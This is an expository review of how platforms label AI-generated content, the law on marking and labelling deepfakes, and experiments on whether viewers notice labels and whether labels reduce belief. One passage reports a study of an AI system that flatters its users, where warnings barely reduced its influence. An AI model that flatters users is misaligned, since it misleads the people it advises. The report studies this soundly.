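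Once the marks are gone, a platform has to rely on the poster's honesty or make its own guess. In August 2026, Instagram, TikTok and YouTube all required creators to label realistic AI content, though Instagram's rule did not cover still images. X offered a label but did not require creators to use it. In November, Hutchinson reported in *X experiments with expanded AI transparency labels* (2026) that X was testing automatic detection and tagging of posts that may be AI-generated. In December, Hutchinson reported in *Instagram expands enforcement of AI content labeling* (2026) that Instagram was putting more of the responsibility on creators.

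Platforms that guess whether content is AI-generated risk labelling genuine work as AI. Gao, Ahmed and colleagues (2026), in *Governance of AI-Generated Content*, examined the policies of 40 platforms in 2025 and found that only two, Pinterest and Vimeo, let people appeal against a wrong label. YouTube lets creators remove labels applied by its internal detection system, but not those based on more reliable signals such as metadata. This lets honest film-makers remove false labels, but it also helps deceivers who have stripped the metadata, because they can remove the only label their videos could still receive.

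Besides labelling deepfakes, platforms remove them, show them to fewer people or restrict them by age. When Rijsbosch and colleagues checked two to four weeks later, four of the deepfakes had disappeared, two of them labelled, and X had age-restricted four others, all sexual. EU law requires platforms to report such decisions to a public database, but the database has no filter for labelling decisions, so outsiders can't use it to check how much AI content platforms label.

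### Are platforms getting better?

Earlier tests had worse results. For The Washington Post's *We uploaded a fake video to 8 social apps* (2025), reporters made a video with OpenAI's Sora, confirmed that it had Content Credentials and posted it to eight platforms, all of which stripped the credentials. Only YouTube showed any disclosure, a notice in the video's description that did not mention AI.

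Indicator tried the same thing on a larger scale that autumn, with 516 posts on Instagram, LinkedIn, Pinterest, TikTok and YouTube. The platforms labelled 169 of them. Google and Meta regularly failed to label the output of their own tools, and TikTok labelled only videos made with its in-app generator. For its March 2026 follow-up, *AI labeling is still very much a work in progress*, Indicator made more than 200 images and videos with tools from Google, Meta and OpenAI. Every platform except Instagram had improved, but the best of them still failed to label a third.

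| Audit | Date | What the auditors examined | Share labelled |
|---|---|---|---|
| Stanusch and colleagues | June 2025 | AI posts found by hashtag search | TikTok 42% and 59% in two rounds; Instagram 3 of 13 |
| The Washington Post | October 2025 | One Sora video uploaded to eight platforms | 1 of 8 |
| Indicator | October 2025 | 516 uploads to five platforms | 33% |
| Indicator | March 2026 | Over 200 AI files, five platforms | LinkedIn and Pinterest 67%; YouTube about 50%; TikTok about a third; Instagram 14% |
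| Rijsbosch and colleagues | August 2026 | 43 deepfakes found by keyword search | 33% |
| Rijsbosch and colleagues | September 2026 | 59 uploads to four platforms | 61% |

The audits in this table used different methods, so their results don't form a single trend. An upload test starts from files that are certainly AI-made and usually marked, so it measures whether platforms read the marks. A search finds whatever people have posted, and its denominator is the posts that human coders recognized as AI. The auditors also counted different things as labels. Stanusch and colleagues included hashtags and captions on TikTok, which Rijsbosch and colleagues left out, and the Washington Post gave YouTube credit for a notice that most viewers would never open. The mix of platforms and tools also changed each time. LinkedIn and Pinterest, which did best in March, were not in the September test.

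It is safer to compare only the results for content from Google, Meta and OpenAI. Instagram labelled 15 of 105 images from these companies in March and all five files in September. Five files is a very small sample, but a platform that still labelled one in seven would almost never label all five. Together with Instagram's perfect score on Content Credentials, this is good evidence that it has begun to read marks it used to ignore. The results for TikTok (three of five) and YouTube (one of two) are not evidence of a similar change.

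Automatic labels have also become more common relative to voluntary ones. In June 2025, Stanusch and colleagues found only one AI video on TikTok that the platform, rather than the creator, had labelled. In the posts that Rijsbosch and colleagues collected 14 months later, creators had applied only 37 percent of TikTok's labels. On YouTube, the labelled share rose sharply among videos uploaded from July 2026, soon after the platform introduced its new detection system. The Next Web's *YouTube will now automatically label AI-generated videos* reports that YouTube promised not to demote labelled videos or cut off their advertising income.

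### Who has to mark, show and preserve

European law gives these jobs to different parties. Article 50 of the AI Act requires providers of generative AI to put machine-readable marks in their output. The duty has applied since 2 August 2026 to systems launched on or after that date, and providers of older systems had until 2 December to comply, according to Lewis Silkin's *Council of the EU gives AI Omnibus final green light* (2026). Rijsbosch and colleagues ran their upload test during this grace period, and 15 of their 17 files had marks anyway. The end of the grace period will probably change little for mainstream tools, since most of the losses in that test happened after the file reached a platform.

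The separate duty to label deepfakes covers only professional use. The European Commission's non-binding *Guidelines on the implementation of the transparency obligations for certain AI systems* (2026) list personal deepfakes spread on social media among the exempt uses. The exemption ends when someone regularly earns money from the activity, so it should not cover a channel run for regular income from AI videos. Deepfakes made before 2 August 2026 also need no label. The penalty for breaking the duty can reach 15 million euros or 3 percent of a company's worldwide turnover, whichever is higher, with a lower cap for small firms.

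The guidelines allow publishers to meet their duty by using a platform's labelling tool, provided that the resulting label is clear and distinguishable. A label that people can easily overlook, such as one hidden under layers of menus, does not qualify. A company that uses Instagram's tool may therefore still be in breach if Instagram places the label in the folded description.

Under both the draft and final guidelines, Article 50 does not cover platforms that only host deepfakes. The guidelines encourage these platforms to preserve marks but do not require it. When a private person posts a deepfake for fun, the AI Act requires the AI company to have marked the file, but it does not require anyone to tell the viewer.

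The EU's Digital Services Act partly covers this case. It requires platforms with more than 45 million monthly users in the EU to assess and reduce systemic risks, including risks to elections and public debate. It suggests prominent labels on deepfakes, regardless of who made them or with what software, but platforms may choose other measures if they are reasonable and effective. The Commission's separate guidelines on elections go a little further. They recommend that a label stay on when users share the content on the same platform (Sekwenz, 2026, *When Is Content "AI-Generated Enough"?*). That would not have helped with the explosion clip, which spread from YouTube to TikTok.

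China's labelling measures, which took effect on 1 September 2025, place the duty on platforms directly. AI services must put a mark in the metadata and, where content could confuse the public, add a label that people can perceive. Users must declare the AI content they post. Platforms must check each upload's metadata and show a notice if they find a mark. If they find no mark, they must still label the post as possibly AI-generated if the user declares it, or as suspected AI if they detect signs of it themselves. The measures forbid anyone to maliciously delete, alter, forge or hide these marks.

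California's AB 853, signed in October 2025, amended the state's AI Transparency Act. As enacted, it delayed the duties of large AI providers until 2 August 2026 and added duties for large platforms from 1 January 2027. Platforms will have to detect provenance data that follows an established standard, tell users when it indicates that AI was used, and let them inspect it. They may not knowingly strip such data where keeping it is technically feasible, but this rule does not help when someone removed the data before uploading the file. To comply, several of the platforms that Rijsbosch and colleagues tested would have to change how they process uploads.

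## Whether viewers notice a label and understand it

Even a label that is visible without a click can fail, because people scroll past it or read it without knowing what it means. Researchers have studied this by recording where people look, asking them afterwards what they remember, and asking what they think a label means.

Eye-tracking cameras record where a person looks. Someone who never looks directly at a small line of text has almost certainly not read it, although people may notice a large or colourful label at the edge of their vision. Looking at a label is weaker evidence of having read it, because people can look straight at words without taking them in.

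A recall test asks people, after they have viewed the content, whether they saw a label or what it said. A correct answer suggests that the person noticed or understood the label, unless they guessed. A wrong answer is harder to interpret, because the person may have read the label, taken it into account and then forgotten it.

Tests of understanding measure what people infer from a label. Researchers usually make sure participants have read the label first, so these tests can show how people interpret its wording but not how many would have noticed the label.

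### Looking at a label without registering it

*Invisible transparency* (Jost, Kruschinski and colleagues, 2022) offers the clearest comparison of looking at a notice and remembering it. It studied an older kind of notice, the disclaimers that tell Facebook users that a political post is a paid advertisement. In 2019, the researchers asked students in a laboratory in Germany to browse an invented Facebook feed as they normally would. The feed contained six posts from media outlets and one ad from a German party. The final sample was 177 people.

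The researchers compared three disclaimers. Facebook's older version was the word "sponsored" in small type near the top of the ad. The version that replaced it in Europe in 2019 also named the party that had paid. The researchers designed the third, which had the same words as Facebook's newer version but in a blue frame around the whole ad. They counted people as having looked at a disclaimer if their gaze rested on it for at least 80 milliseconds. Afterwards they asked participants how many posts in the feed had been sponsored, and counted "one" as correct recall.

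| Disclaimer | People | Looked at it | Correct recall | Correct recall among those who looked | Correct recall among those who did not look |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| "Sponsored" | 103 | 36% | 10% | 5% | 12% |
| "Sponsored", with the party's name | 39 | 41% | 18% | 19% | 17% |
| Same words in a blue frame | 35 | 43% | 49% | 73% | 30% |

The last column and the sizes of the two smaller groups follow from the percentages that Jost and colleagues published.

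Most people never looked at the disclaimer, whichever version they saw, and the small differences in how many looked could be due to chance. But recall was nearly three times as high with the blue frame as with Facebook's newer version, even though the wording was identical and about the same share of people looked.

With Facebook's own disclaimers, people who looked at the words were no more likely to answer correctly than people who did not. Apparently they did not connect the notice with the post or did not think it worth remembering. The frame may have helped by making it clear that the words applied to the whole ad. If so, a law that requires a label to be visible leaves out much of what makes a label work, because both of Facebook's versions were visible.

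The groups were small, and 73 percent means 11 people out of 15. Some correct answers must be guesses, or deductions from the ad itself. When the researchers asked whether the post had felt like an advertisement and had been marked as one, even people who saw Facebook's newer version averaged 3.1 out of 5, presumably because a party's ad looks like an ad. But viewers who miss the label on a realistic deepfake will find little in the picture to show that it is AI-generated.

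### Type size and time on screen

Research on AI labels gives fewer exact rates, but it also suggests that many people miss them. In 2024 Scott Brennen and colleagues at New York University's Center on Technology Policy showed people video ads for fictional candidates in county elections. Some ads carried the AI disclaimer that Michigan requires, some carried Florida's, and some had none. The study had a thousand participants, according to Engadget's *Viewers don't trust candidates who use generative AI in political ads*. In Marketplace's *AI labels on digital political ads might backfire on candidates, research shows* (2024), Brennen said the labels had small effects, partly because many viewers did not notice them. Summarizing the wider research in a July 2026 radio report by Jackson (2026) for NPR, he said that voters typically fail to notice disclaimers in ads.

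Small type is one likely reason viewers miss labels. In 2026 the foundation of the American Association of Political Consultants (AAPC) tested two versions of a mock ad for a mayoral candidate, one made without AI and one in which AI generated the candidate's voice and facial expressions. Different groups saw each version with or without the sentence "This ad has been manipulated or generated by artificial intelligence," and recorded their reactions as they watched. According to Campaigns & Elections' *AI Disclaimers on Campaign Ads Are Sowing Mistrust, Study Finds*, many viewers didn't notice the sentence when it was in smaller type. Overall, viewers paid more attention to the ad once the disclaimer appeared, and the larger type also lowered their trust.

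Campaigns & Elections doesn't report what percentage of viewers noticed the disclaimers, so the study supports the direction of the effect but not its size. The sponsor also has an interest in the result, because political consultants have to put these disclaimers on their clients' ads. The AAPC Foundation's announcement, *Disclosed but Not Understood* (2026), presents the results as evidence that voters may not interpret disclaimers as lawmakers intended and sometimes do not see them at all. It is still plausible that voters miss small type. If a disclaimer reduces trust in a campaign only when people notice it, the campaign will want the smallest type that the law allows. Where no law sets a minimum, one would expect disclaimers like the faded lettering in the corner of the Talarico ad.

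How long a label stays on screen matters too. MediaScience, an advertising research company, showed video ads to 900 people in the United States in 2026. It compared ads without a label with four formats that American and European legislators were considering:

- text during the first three seconds
- text from the fourth second to the sixth
- text throughout the ad
- an icon throughout the ad

All four label formats made viewers more aware that AI had created the ad. TV Technology's *Study* reports that awareness rose by 28 percent with text in the first three seconds and by 36 percent with continuous text. The icon was the least effective, although 42 percent of respondents preferred it to the other formats. People may like an icon because it is easy to ignore. Viewers also have to learn what a symbol such as Gemini's means.

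Continuous text worked best, but even then only about half of respondents knew that AI had generated the ad, according to Marketing Dive. The other half missed or disregarded text that was on the screen from beginning to end. The size of the label's effect is unclear because the 36 percent rise in awareness could be relative or in percentage points. If it is relative, about a third of the people who saw no label already suspected AI, and the label added roughly 13 percentage points. If it is in percentage points, only about one in eight suspected AI without a label, and the label informed more than a third of viewers.

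MediaScience also has a commercial interest, because it developed an AI video platform that was part of the study. Its main result, that labels do not hurt an ad's performance, benefits anyone who sells AI-made ads. The consultants' foundation reported that labels do hurt the performance of political ads. Both found that less conspicuous disclosures often fail to inform people, and this shared finding is more persuasive because it does not depend on which of them is right about ad performance.

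The NRSC's small lettering was fully legible for only a few seconds. MediaScience's results suggest that keeping the words readable throughout would have informed more viewers, though perhaps not most.

### A caption under a news picture

Still images give people more time to read a label, but this may not help much. In *AI Images, Labels and News Demand*, Adena, Alabrese and colleagues (2025) asked 2,870 UK adults to read a real news article about protests in California. Some saw the original news agency photograph, with or without its credit line. Others saw a close imitation made with OpenAI's DALL·E, either without a caption or with one stating that the image was AI-generated and naming the tool. After deciding whether to sign up for the outlet's newsletter, participants answered yes or no to whether the image had been AI-generated.

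Of the people who had just read a page that identified the AI image as such, 51.6 percent said it was AI-generated, which is little better than chance. Without the label, 45.8 percent said so. Answers were similar for the real photograph, which 47.2 percent called AI-generated when it had no credit and 42.9 percent when it had one.

A simple model gives a rough idea of how many people the label informed. Suppose that a share *x* of readers noticed the label, believed it and remembered it, and that they all answered yes. Suppose also that everyone else answered as people did when there was no label. Then

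$$x+(1-x)\times 0.458=0.516,$$

which gives an *x* of about 11 percent. The same reasoning applied to the photographer's credit gives about 9 percent. With roughly 720 people in each group, chance alone could have moved the first estimate anywhere between about 1 and 20 percent. It is still a very low number for a label that stated the facts correctly, right beneath the picture.

Adena and colleagues deny that inattention explains the confusion, because people spent more than 90 seconds on the page on average. But someone can read an article closely and still ignore the small print under its picture, and the researchers themselves suggest elsewhere in the paper that many viewers don't pay attention to labels. Poor memory probably contributed too, since nobody had told participants that the picture's origin would matter. The experiment used only one article and one pair of images, so a different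 caption might have worked better.

The result also shows why recall tests need a comparison group. Nearly all of the 51.6 percent of people who correctly identified the labelled image would probably have given the same answer without the label. If the researchers had reported only that percentage, it would have looked as if about half the viewers had noticed the label.

### Paid participants and ordinary scrolling

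People in an experiment look at content because a researcher has put it in front of them, whereas people browsing a feed can leave a post after a second. Jost and colleagues came closest to ordinary browsing, since participants could scroll freely and stop when they wanted, but participants knew that a camera was recording their gaze. They spent an average of 14 seconds on the party's ad, which is a long time for a post they hadn't asked to see.

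Other studies direct people's attention much more strongly. *EEG and Eye-Tracking Evidence That AI Disclosure Shapes Face Evaluation* (Mitrevska, Donat and colleagues, 2026) showed 30 people 240 faces, half AI-generated and half real, one at a time for four seconds each. Each face had either no label or a label in the bottom right corner reading "Made with AI" or "Made by a human", and the label was sometimes false. After every face, participants rated how likely it was that AI had created it.

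When an image had a label, people's eyes paused more often and more briefly, but they spent no longer on the image overall. The number of pauses rose by about 4 percent on AI-generated faces and hardly at all on real ones. Labels did not change how quickly people first fixed their gaze on the image. The study counted looks at the whole image, including the label, so its data do not show how often anyone looked at the label itself.

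Mitrevska and colleagues also recorded electrical activity from the scalp (electroencephalography, or EEG). One response, between 200 and 350 milliseconds after the image appeared, tended to be larger when there was a label. Another, between 300 and 500 milliseconds, tended to be larger when the label contradicted the face's real origin. They conclude that people first register a label and then compare it with the face. The evidence for this sequence is suggestive at best, because the 95 percent intervals for both effects include zero. The label was also too far from the centre of the face to read without moving the eyes, so viewers would have had only half a second to find it, read it and notice the conflict.

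Even if the conclusion is right, it applies to people who expected a question about AI after every image. A corner label can influence how those people look at a face, but the experiment provides no evidence that it would do the same for someone who comes across a fake image of a politician while looking at holiday photos.

Some researchers remove inattentive people from their data. Gamage, Sewwandi and colleagues (2025), in *Labeling Synthetic Content*, asked participants what their label said and dropped those who answered wrongly. They kept 911 of 1,000 responses. The 89 they dropped included unfinished surveys, so fewer than one person in ten failed the check. Gallegos, Shani and colleagues (2026), in *Labeling messages as AI-generated does not reduce their persuasive effects*, studied 1,601 Americans and gave some of them a label stating who or what had written a message. Of those who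 got a label, 92 percent believed it.

These figures measure different things, but they show how much the set-up matters. When researchers make sure that people read a label, more than nine in ten can report it or accept it. When a label has to compete for attention with an ad or an article, the share who know what it disclosed falls to about half in MediaScience's best case, and Adena and colleagues' results suggest that the label itself may inform only about one person in ten. The first kind of experiment can show how a label affects people who have read it. To predict the effect on a whole audience, one has to multiply that effect by the share who would notice the label, which could easily make it several times smaller.

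Ordinary browsing may make some fakes easier to spot than they are in the laboratory. Regular users of a platform may learn where its labels appear, whereas participants in an experiment often see a design for the first time. Commenters may point out that a video is fake, and a viewer who doubts a video can go back and look for a label. These advantages mostly help people who are already suspicious, because a viewer who thinks a video is real has no reason to look for a label. None of these researchers measured how often people notice labels on a live platform, so it is uncertain how much to lower the laboratory rates for ordinary scrolling, but for casual viewers those rates are more likely to be too high than too low.

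### What people take "AI-generated" to mean

People who notice a label still have to interpret it. Altay and Gilardi (2024), in *People are skeptical of headlines labeled as AI-generated*, ran two experiments with a total of 4,976 people in the United States and the United Kingdom. Participants correctly did not take "AI-generated" to mean "false", since a headline written by AI may be accurate. But they tended to assume that AI had written the labelled headlines entirely, with no human supervision. This made them more sceptical of labelled headlines, even when the headlines were true or written by people.

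That assumption goes well beyond what the label states. A newspaper that uses AI to shorten a headline and a website that publishes automatically generated text without checking it might both use the words "AI-generated", and readers would apparently picture the website in both cases. In Adena and colleagues' experiment, one participant read the caption under the picture in a human-written article and wrote, "I assume the whole article, not just the photo, is AI generated."

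Altay and Gilardi studied text, and people may read the same words differently on a video. If the assumption does carry over, viewers who thought AI had produced the whole Talarico ad might conclude that the old posts were invented too, when they were real. The label would then have corrected the belief that a camera filmed Talarico but created a false belief about what he once wrote.

A label's design affects how viewers interpret it less than one might expect. Gamage and colleagues compared ten labels that varied in tone, icon and colour, position, and amount of detail. Some used alarming words such as "deepfake", and others used neutral ones such as "Made with AI". Each participant saw eight images styled as social media posts, four real and four AI-generated or edited, and rated how likely they were to believe that AI had created or significantly altered each one. Each of the ten label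 groups saw a single label design on all eight images, and a control group saw no labels.

All ten labels made people more likely to believe that AI was involved. "Made with AI" at the bottom of the image had the strongest effect, with an average rating of 3.5 out of 5, closely followed by the same words above the image with an icon. But the choice of design explained less than 1 percent of the variation in people's ratings. Plain wording worked about as well as any alternative, including alarming wording.

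The ratings in this experiment measure how readily people believe a label, so a higher rating does not necessarily mean better understanding. Half of the labelled images were real, and participants who believed the labels on those images were wrong. A label design that scored well would be equally good at convincing people that a real photograph was fake.

Participants put most trust in a detailed label modelled on Content Credentials, which averaged 3.4 out of 5, compared with 3.0 to 3.4 for the others. This score could overstate the benefit of fuller explanations, because it may come only from people patient enough to read the label. The 1,000 participants were divided at random among eleven groups, so each group should have started with about 90. Only 62 remained in the detailed-label group, compared with 98 in the group that saw "Made with AI" at the bottom. The most natural explanation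 is that more people failed the question about what the detailed label said.

### Which mistake the wording corrects

A label's wording also determines which false belief it addresses. In earlier research by Epstein and colleagues, described by Gamage and colleagues, people most consistently connected the term "AI-generated" with content that AI had made, but the term was a poor guide to whether content was misleading. "Manipulated" and "not real" worked best for identifying misleading content.

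Of the two state disclaimers in the New York University experiment, only Florida's mentions AI. It says the video was "created in whole or in part with the use of generative artificial intelligence". Michigan's describes the video as "manipulated by technical means" and warns that it shows speech or conduct "that did not occur". When Brennen's team asked viewers which technologies might have produced the ads, people who saw Michigan's wording generally named things like video editing, as did people who saw no label.

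Michigan's label therefore failed as a disclosure of AI. But voters who think an editor faked a speech still know that the candidate never gave it, which matters more to most voters than whether AI was used. Florida's wording identifies the technology but leaves open whether the event happened. The phrase "in whole or in part" is also vague about how the technology was used, since it covers both a fabricated speech and an AI-generated sky behind a real one.

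Michigan can use the stronger wording because it requires the label only on deceptive uses of AI, while Florida requires one on every use in political ads. Jackson reports that Brennen would prefer rules that do not depend on the technology, because fake content can deceive people whether its maker used AI, Photoshop or an actor.

A label could combine the two statements, for example by telling viewers that AI made the footage and that the candidate never said these words. The disclaimer in the AAPC Foundation's study used the words "manipulated or generated", which cover more cases but don't tell viewers which one applies. Most viewers wouldn't finish reading an accurate notice for the Talarico ad in three seconds, because it would have to state that he wrote the posts but never recorded this reading of them, and that the NRSC added the remarks in between.

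## Whether a label that is seen changes belief

Viewers can notice and understand a label and still believe what the content suggests. The best evidence that labels reduce such beliefs comes from two online experiments with a total of 7,579 Americans, which Wittenberg and colleagues reported in a 2025 article.

### Labels on misleading images

Each participant saw one social media post with an image that journalists or fact-checkers had identified as AI-generated and misleading. One post suggested that Donald Trump had confronted police officers during an arrest in New York, and another that Joe Biden had converted to Buddhism. Some participants saw the post alone, and others saw it with a label in a small banner below the image. All participants rated how likely they were to share the post, then answered unrelated questions so that the label would no longer be fresh in their minds. Finally,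 they rated their belief in the claim on a five-point scale.

Across all the labels, belief was on average 0.21 standard deviations lower with a label in the first experiment and 0.25 lower in the second. The standard deviation measures how widely people's answers spread around the average. If the ratings followed a bell curve, a fall of 0.25 would move someone from the middle of the unlabelled group to a point where 60 percent of that group believed the claim more strongly. On a five-point scale, that is usually between a quarter and a third of a point.

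Wittenberg and colleagues call these effects modest. But the averages include people who said they had not noticed the banner at first, so the effect on those who read it was probably larger. People may also have had little belief in a story as far-fetched as Biden's conversion to begin with, so a label could not reduce it much. The second experiment used 29 different posts, so the result probably does not depend on one unusual image.

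Every claim in these experiments was false, so any loss of belief counted as a gain in accuracy. A label that made people doubt everything would have scored just as well. Labels may have this effect, since Altay and Gilardi found that people also doubted labelled headlines that were true.

### Process labels and harm labels

The same experiments compared process labels such as "AI-Generated" with harm labels such as "Misleading". The table shows how much each label changed belief, in standard deviations.

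| Label | What it told people | First experiment | Second experiment |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI-Generated | AI generated the image | −0.14 | −0.23 |
| Altered | Someone edited or digitally altered it | | −0.17 |
| Manipulated | Someone altered, manipulated or fabricated it | −0.27 | |
| False | Independent fact-checkers had reviewed it | −0.23 | |
| Misleading | It could mislead people | | −0.21 |
| Misleading and AI-Generated | Both statements | | −0.34 |
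| Misleading and Altered | Both statements | | −0.28 |

For the three single labels in the second experiment, the figures follow from the averages that Wittenberg and colleagues published.

In the first experiment, "AI-Generated" reduced belief only about half as much as "Manipulated" and somewhat less than "False", though chance could explain the difference from "False". In the second, which used twice as many posts, the plain AI label reduced belief about as much as the warning that the image could mislead people. The evidence that harm labels reduce belief more than process labels is therefore weak. The banner that combined the AI label and the warning had the largest effect, but it was less than 0.44, the sum of their separate effects.

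A process label probably reduces belief because people treat it as a hint about truth. Participants reported that every label helped them at least somewhat in judging whether the content was true, including labels that only described how it was made. This helps platforms that don't want to rule on what is misleading, because a neutral label seems to have much of the same effect as a warning. But the same inference would lead people to doubt a true story illustrated with an AI image.

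The AI label had almost no effect on people's stated willingness to share the post, which fell by 0.04 standard deviations in the first experiment and 0.07 in the second. Neither fall is distinguishable from zero. The other three labels in the first experiment did make people less willing to share. *From AI labels to trust* similarly found that labels made AI-generated videos seem less authentic but did not directly change people's trust in them or willingness to share them. Someone who has stopped believing a fake may still pass it on because it is funny, and the next copy may have no label.

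### What remains after a warning

Everyone in these experiments saw the misleading image, so the results do not show how much influence a labelled image still had. Measuring that takes a control group that never receives the false information. If *C* is the average judgement in the control group, *U* the average among people who see the fake without a warning, and *W* the average among people who see it with one, then the share of the fake's effect that remains is

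$$\frac{W-C}{U-C}.$$

The share of the effect that remains after a warning would be zero if the warning worked perfectly and one if it did nothing. Psychologists have often found that ordinary misinformation keeps some of its influence on people's judgement after they learn that it is false, which they call the continued influence effect.

Clark and Lewandowsky (2026), in *The continued influence of AI-generated deepfake videos despite transparency warnings*, tested whether this effect also occurs with deepfakes. In their first two experiments, 450 Americans read about John Carter, a fictional local official, and watched a minute of what looked like secret footage of him in a bar. In the deepfake, Carter admitted taking a bribe. The control group saw a version in which slot machine noise drowned out the incriminating words.

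Before watching the deepfake, some participants read a specific warning that the video had been "identified and flagged as a deepfake video". Others read a generic warning that deepfakes exist. Both warnings explained that deepfakes appear to show people doing or saying things they never did or said. Afterwards, participants rated whether Carter was guilty of a crime, from −3 (definitely not) through 0 ("impossible to say") to +3 (definitely yes). They also explained their answers, which the researchers used to count how many people thought him guilty at least partly because of the video.

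Only the second experiment had all three groups that the calculation needs:

| Group | Average guilt rating | Share of effect left | Thought him guilty because of the video | Share of effect left |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Control | −0.29 | | 10.4% | |
| Deepfake, no warning | 2.14 | 100% | 86.5% | 100% |
| Deepfake, generic warning | 0.73 | 42% | 62.5% | 68% |
| Deepfake, specific warning | 0.62 | 37% | 47.1% | 48% |
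| People who accepted that the deepfake was fake after either warning | 0.43 | 30% | 44.7% | 45% |

The specific warning removed nearly two-thirds of the deepfake's effect on the ratings. But almost half of the people who read the warning still thought Carter was guilty because of a video they had just learned was fake.

The groups were small, with between 34 and 48 people in the first four rows. The published test statistics suggest that the true share of the effect that remained after a specific warning could be anywhere from about a tenth to two-thirds. The first experiment used the same video but had no unwarned group. Its warned participants gave an average rating of 0.87, and its control group gave −0.40. If unwarned viewers would again have given 2.14, half of the effect remained. A reasonable estimate from the two experiments is that between a third and a half of the effect on ratings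 remained after the specific warning.

The bottom row matters most for a disclosure condition because it covers people who were warned that the video was fake and believed the warning. It is also the hardest row to interpret, because these 47 people are a self-selected group and seem to include some who answered only "maybe yes" when the researchers asked whether the video was a deepfake. In the first experiment, though, people who accepted that the video was fake rated Carter's guilt at 0.87, the same as warned participants in general.

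The deepfake harmed people's opinion of Carter as well as affecting their beliefs about the bribe. In the first experiment, people who saw the deepfake with a warning rated Carter's unsuitability for a public position at 1.45 on the seven-point scale, compared with 0.13 in the control group.

A third experiment, with 223 people in the United Kingdom, replaced the bribe with a lesser offence. In a fully AI-generated video, a fictional vegan influencer admitted that someone had seen her eating meat. Because of the video, 87.5 percent of those who saw no warning believed this, compared with 56 percent of those who saw a specific warning. A share can't be calculated because the experiment had no control group, but the result is similar to the one for Carter despite the different subject, technology and country.

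### A witness who never spoke

Larger experiments have since confirmed that warnings work only partly. *Credibility attacks do not enhance the impact of deepfake warnings* (Spearing, Norgard and colleagues, 2026) reports two, each with 1,250 people in the United Kingdom. Participants read about a fictional hit-and-run that seriously injured a woman. In the account, a local politician promised that the culprit would face punishment. Everyone except the control group then watched a deepfake in which a woman told a podcast that she had seen the politician driving the car.

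The warning in this study was more explicit than most labels and in effect combined a process label with a harm label. For at least five seconds before the video, participants saw a notice that someone had flagged it as a deepfake and that its content was therefore "likely to be false". The warning made people think Whittaker less guilty, but warned participants still thought him much guiltier than the control group did.

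Because an F-statistic reflects the squared differences between groups, the published test statistics and group sizes allow a rough estimate of how much of the video's effect remained after the warning. In the first experiment, about 55 to 60 percent seems to have remained. That is more than Clark and Lewandowsky's ratings imply, and the groups were about six times as large as theirs.

In the second experiment, a voiceover introduced the witness either as a respected local doctor or as a publicity-seeking socialite with fraud convictions. The warning was less effective when the witness had a bad reputation, the opposite of what the researchers expected, perhaps because there was less belief left to remove. By the same method of estimation, the video kept about two-thirds of its effect despite the warning when the witness was a doctor, and nearly four-fifths when she was a socialite. Spearing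 and colleagues report that with the socialite and a warning, the video still had about half the effect it had with the doctor and no warning.

Judging from the statistics, warned participants also thought Whittaker guiltier when the witness was a doctor. Her reputation should not have mattered to anyone who fully accepted the warning, because they would have believed the video showed software reading a script rather than a witness. Many participants apparently still treated her words as testimony.

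Both studies share a weakness that Clark and Lewandowsky call "nested fiction". Carter and Whittaker do not exist, so participants judged an invented crime from a fake video within an invented story. Some may have answered as they would about a character in a film, where writers usually include an accusation for a reason. Clark and Lewandowsky found no sign of this in people's written explanations, but they concede they can't rule it out. The control groups don't solve the problem, because they had no accusation to interpret.

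### Damage to real politicians

Experiments with real politicians avoid that difficulty. Michael Hameleers of the University of Amsterdam and three colleagues ran one in 2021 and published it as *Radical Right-Wing Political Deepfakes Can Successfully Delegitimize Targeted Political Actors* (2026). More than 3,000 adults in the United States and the Netherlands took part over a week, according to Petrova's *Deepfake videos degrade political reputations even when viewers realize they are fake* (2026). Americans in the deepfake groups saw the Democrat Nancy Pelosi appear to sympathize with the rioters who had stormed the Capitol. Dutch participants in those groups saw Sybrand Buma, a moderate Christian Democrat, appear to give an extreme speech against immigrants.

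Participants found the deepfakes much less believable than genuine speeches, yet their opinion of both politicians fell. It fell most among supporters, because opponents already had a low opinion of them. Some participants read a point-by-point fact-check right after the video. The fact-check made them even less likely to believe the footage, but it did not repair the politician's reputation, even though false belief was supposed to explain the harm.

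Petrova reports that the damage had mostly faded by the end of the week, and that Americans did not become more sympathetic to the riot itself. The fading is somewhat reassuring if a fake appears months before an election, but not if it appears the day before.

Dan (2025), in *Deepfakes as a Democratic Threat*, found that corrections can work much better. In an experiment with 2,085 people, fake videos that implicated an innocent politician in a scandal over sex, corruption or prejudice substantially damaged people's attitudes toward the politician and their voting intentions. A journalistic fact-check greatly reduced the damage, and in some cases eliminated it.

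The two studies' results may differ because their fakes showed different things. A fact-check can show that a politician never took a bribe, which leaves viewers nothing to hold against that person. The distaste people feel while watching a politician they like say something repellent is harder to correct. This explanation is only a guess, because the studies also differed in their countries, politicians and measures. Both fact-checks gave viewers more information than a label does. An "AI-generated" label leaves open whether the politician is innocent, so it would probably undo less of the damage than either fact-check.

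### When the content is an argument

Labels have even less effect when AI-generated text argues for a position. Gallegos and colleagues asked 1,601 people to rate their support, from 0 to 100, for one of four little-discussed American policies, such as allowing colleges to pay student athletes. Participants then read an AI-written message about the policy and rated their support again. Before reading it, some were told that an expert AI model had written the message, some that a human policy expert had, and others were told nothing about its author.

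The messages moved people's views by 9.74 points on average. The difference between the AI label and no label was 0.11 points, with a 95 percent confidence interval from −1.73 to 1.96. Even at the low end of that range, the label would have removed less than a fifth of the message's effect. Nearly everyone believed the label, and excluding those who did not made no real difference, so disbelief can't explain the result. Older people, however, responded less to the message when they thought AI rather than a human expert had written it.

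The word "expert" may have raised people's trust as much as "AI" lowered it. *Toward Meaningful Transparency for AI Chatbots* avoids that problem by testing a plain notice. In this 2026 experiment, talking with a chatbot raised support for a policy by 12.6 points without a label and by 13.1 points with a label identifying it as AI. Almost everyone (97.8 percent) remembered the label afterwards. Telling people that the chatbot intended to persuade them did reduce its influence, as the paper's subtitle states.

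However, disclosing a motive doesn't always help. *Warning labels shift perceptions of sycophantic AI, but not its influence* (2026) tested three labels on an AI system that flatters its users, with 2,610 participants. A basic AI disclosure had no measurable effect on what people thought of the system. Explicit warnings about its flattery made them trust it slightly less, but had little effect on how much its advice influenced them.

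A label can also change how people judge a text without changing their opinion of its subject. Wang, Sturgis and de Kadt (2025), in *AI labeling reduces the perceived accuracy of online content*, showed 3,861 British adults an article about universal basic income, laid out like a BBC News page. For half of them, the article ended with a statement that ChatGPT had generated it. The label lowered the article's perceived accuracy by 0.163 points on a five-point scale and made people less interested in the policy, but it did not change their support for it. This result carries unusual weight because the survey company had recruited its panel at random from British addresses instead of relying on volunteers.

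### A label that made falsehoods more believable

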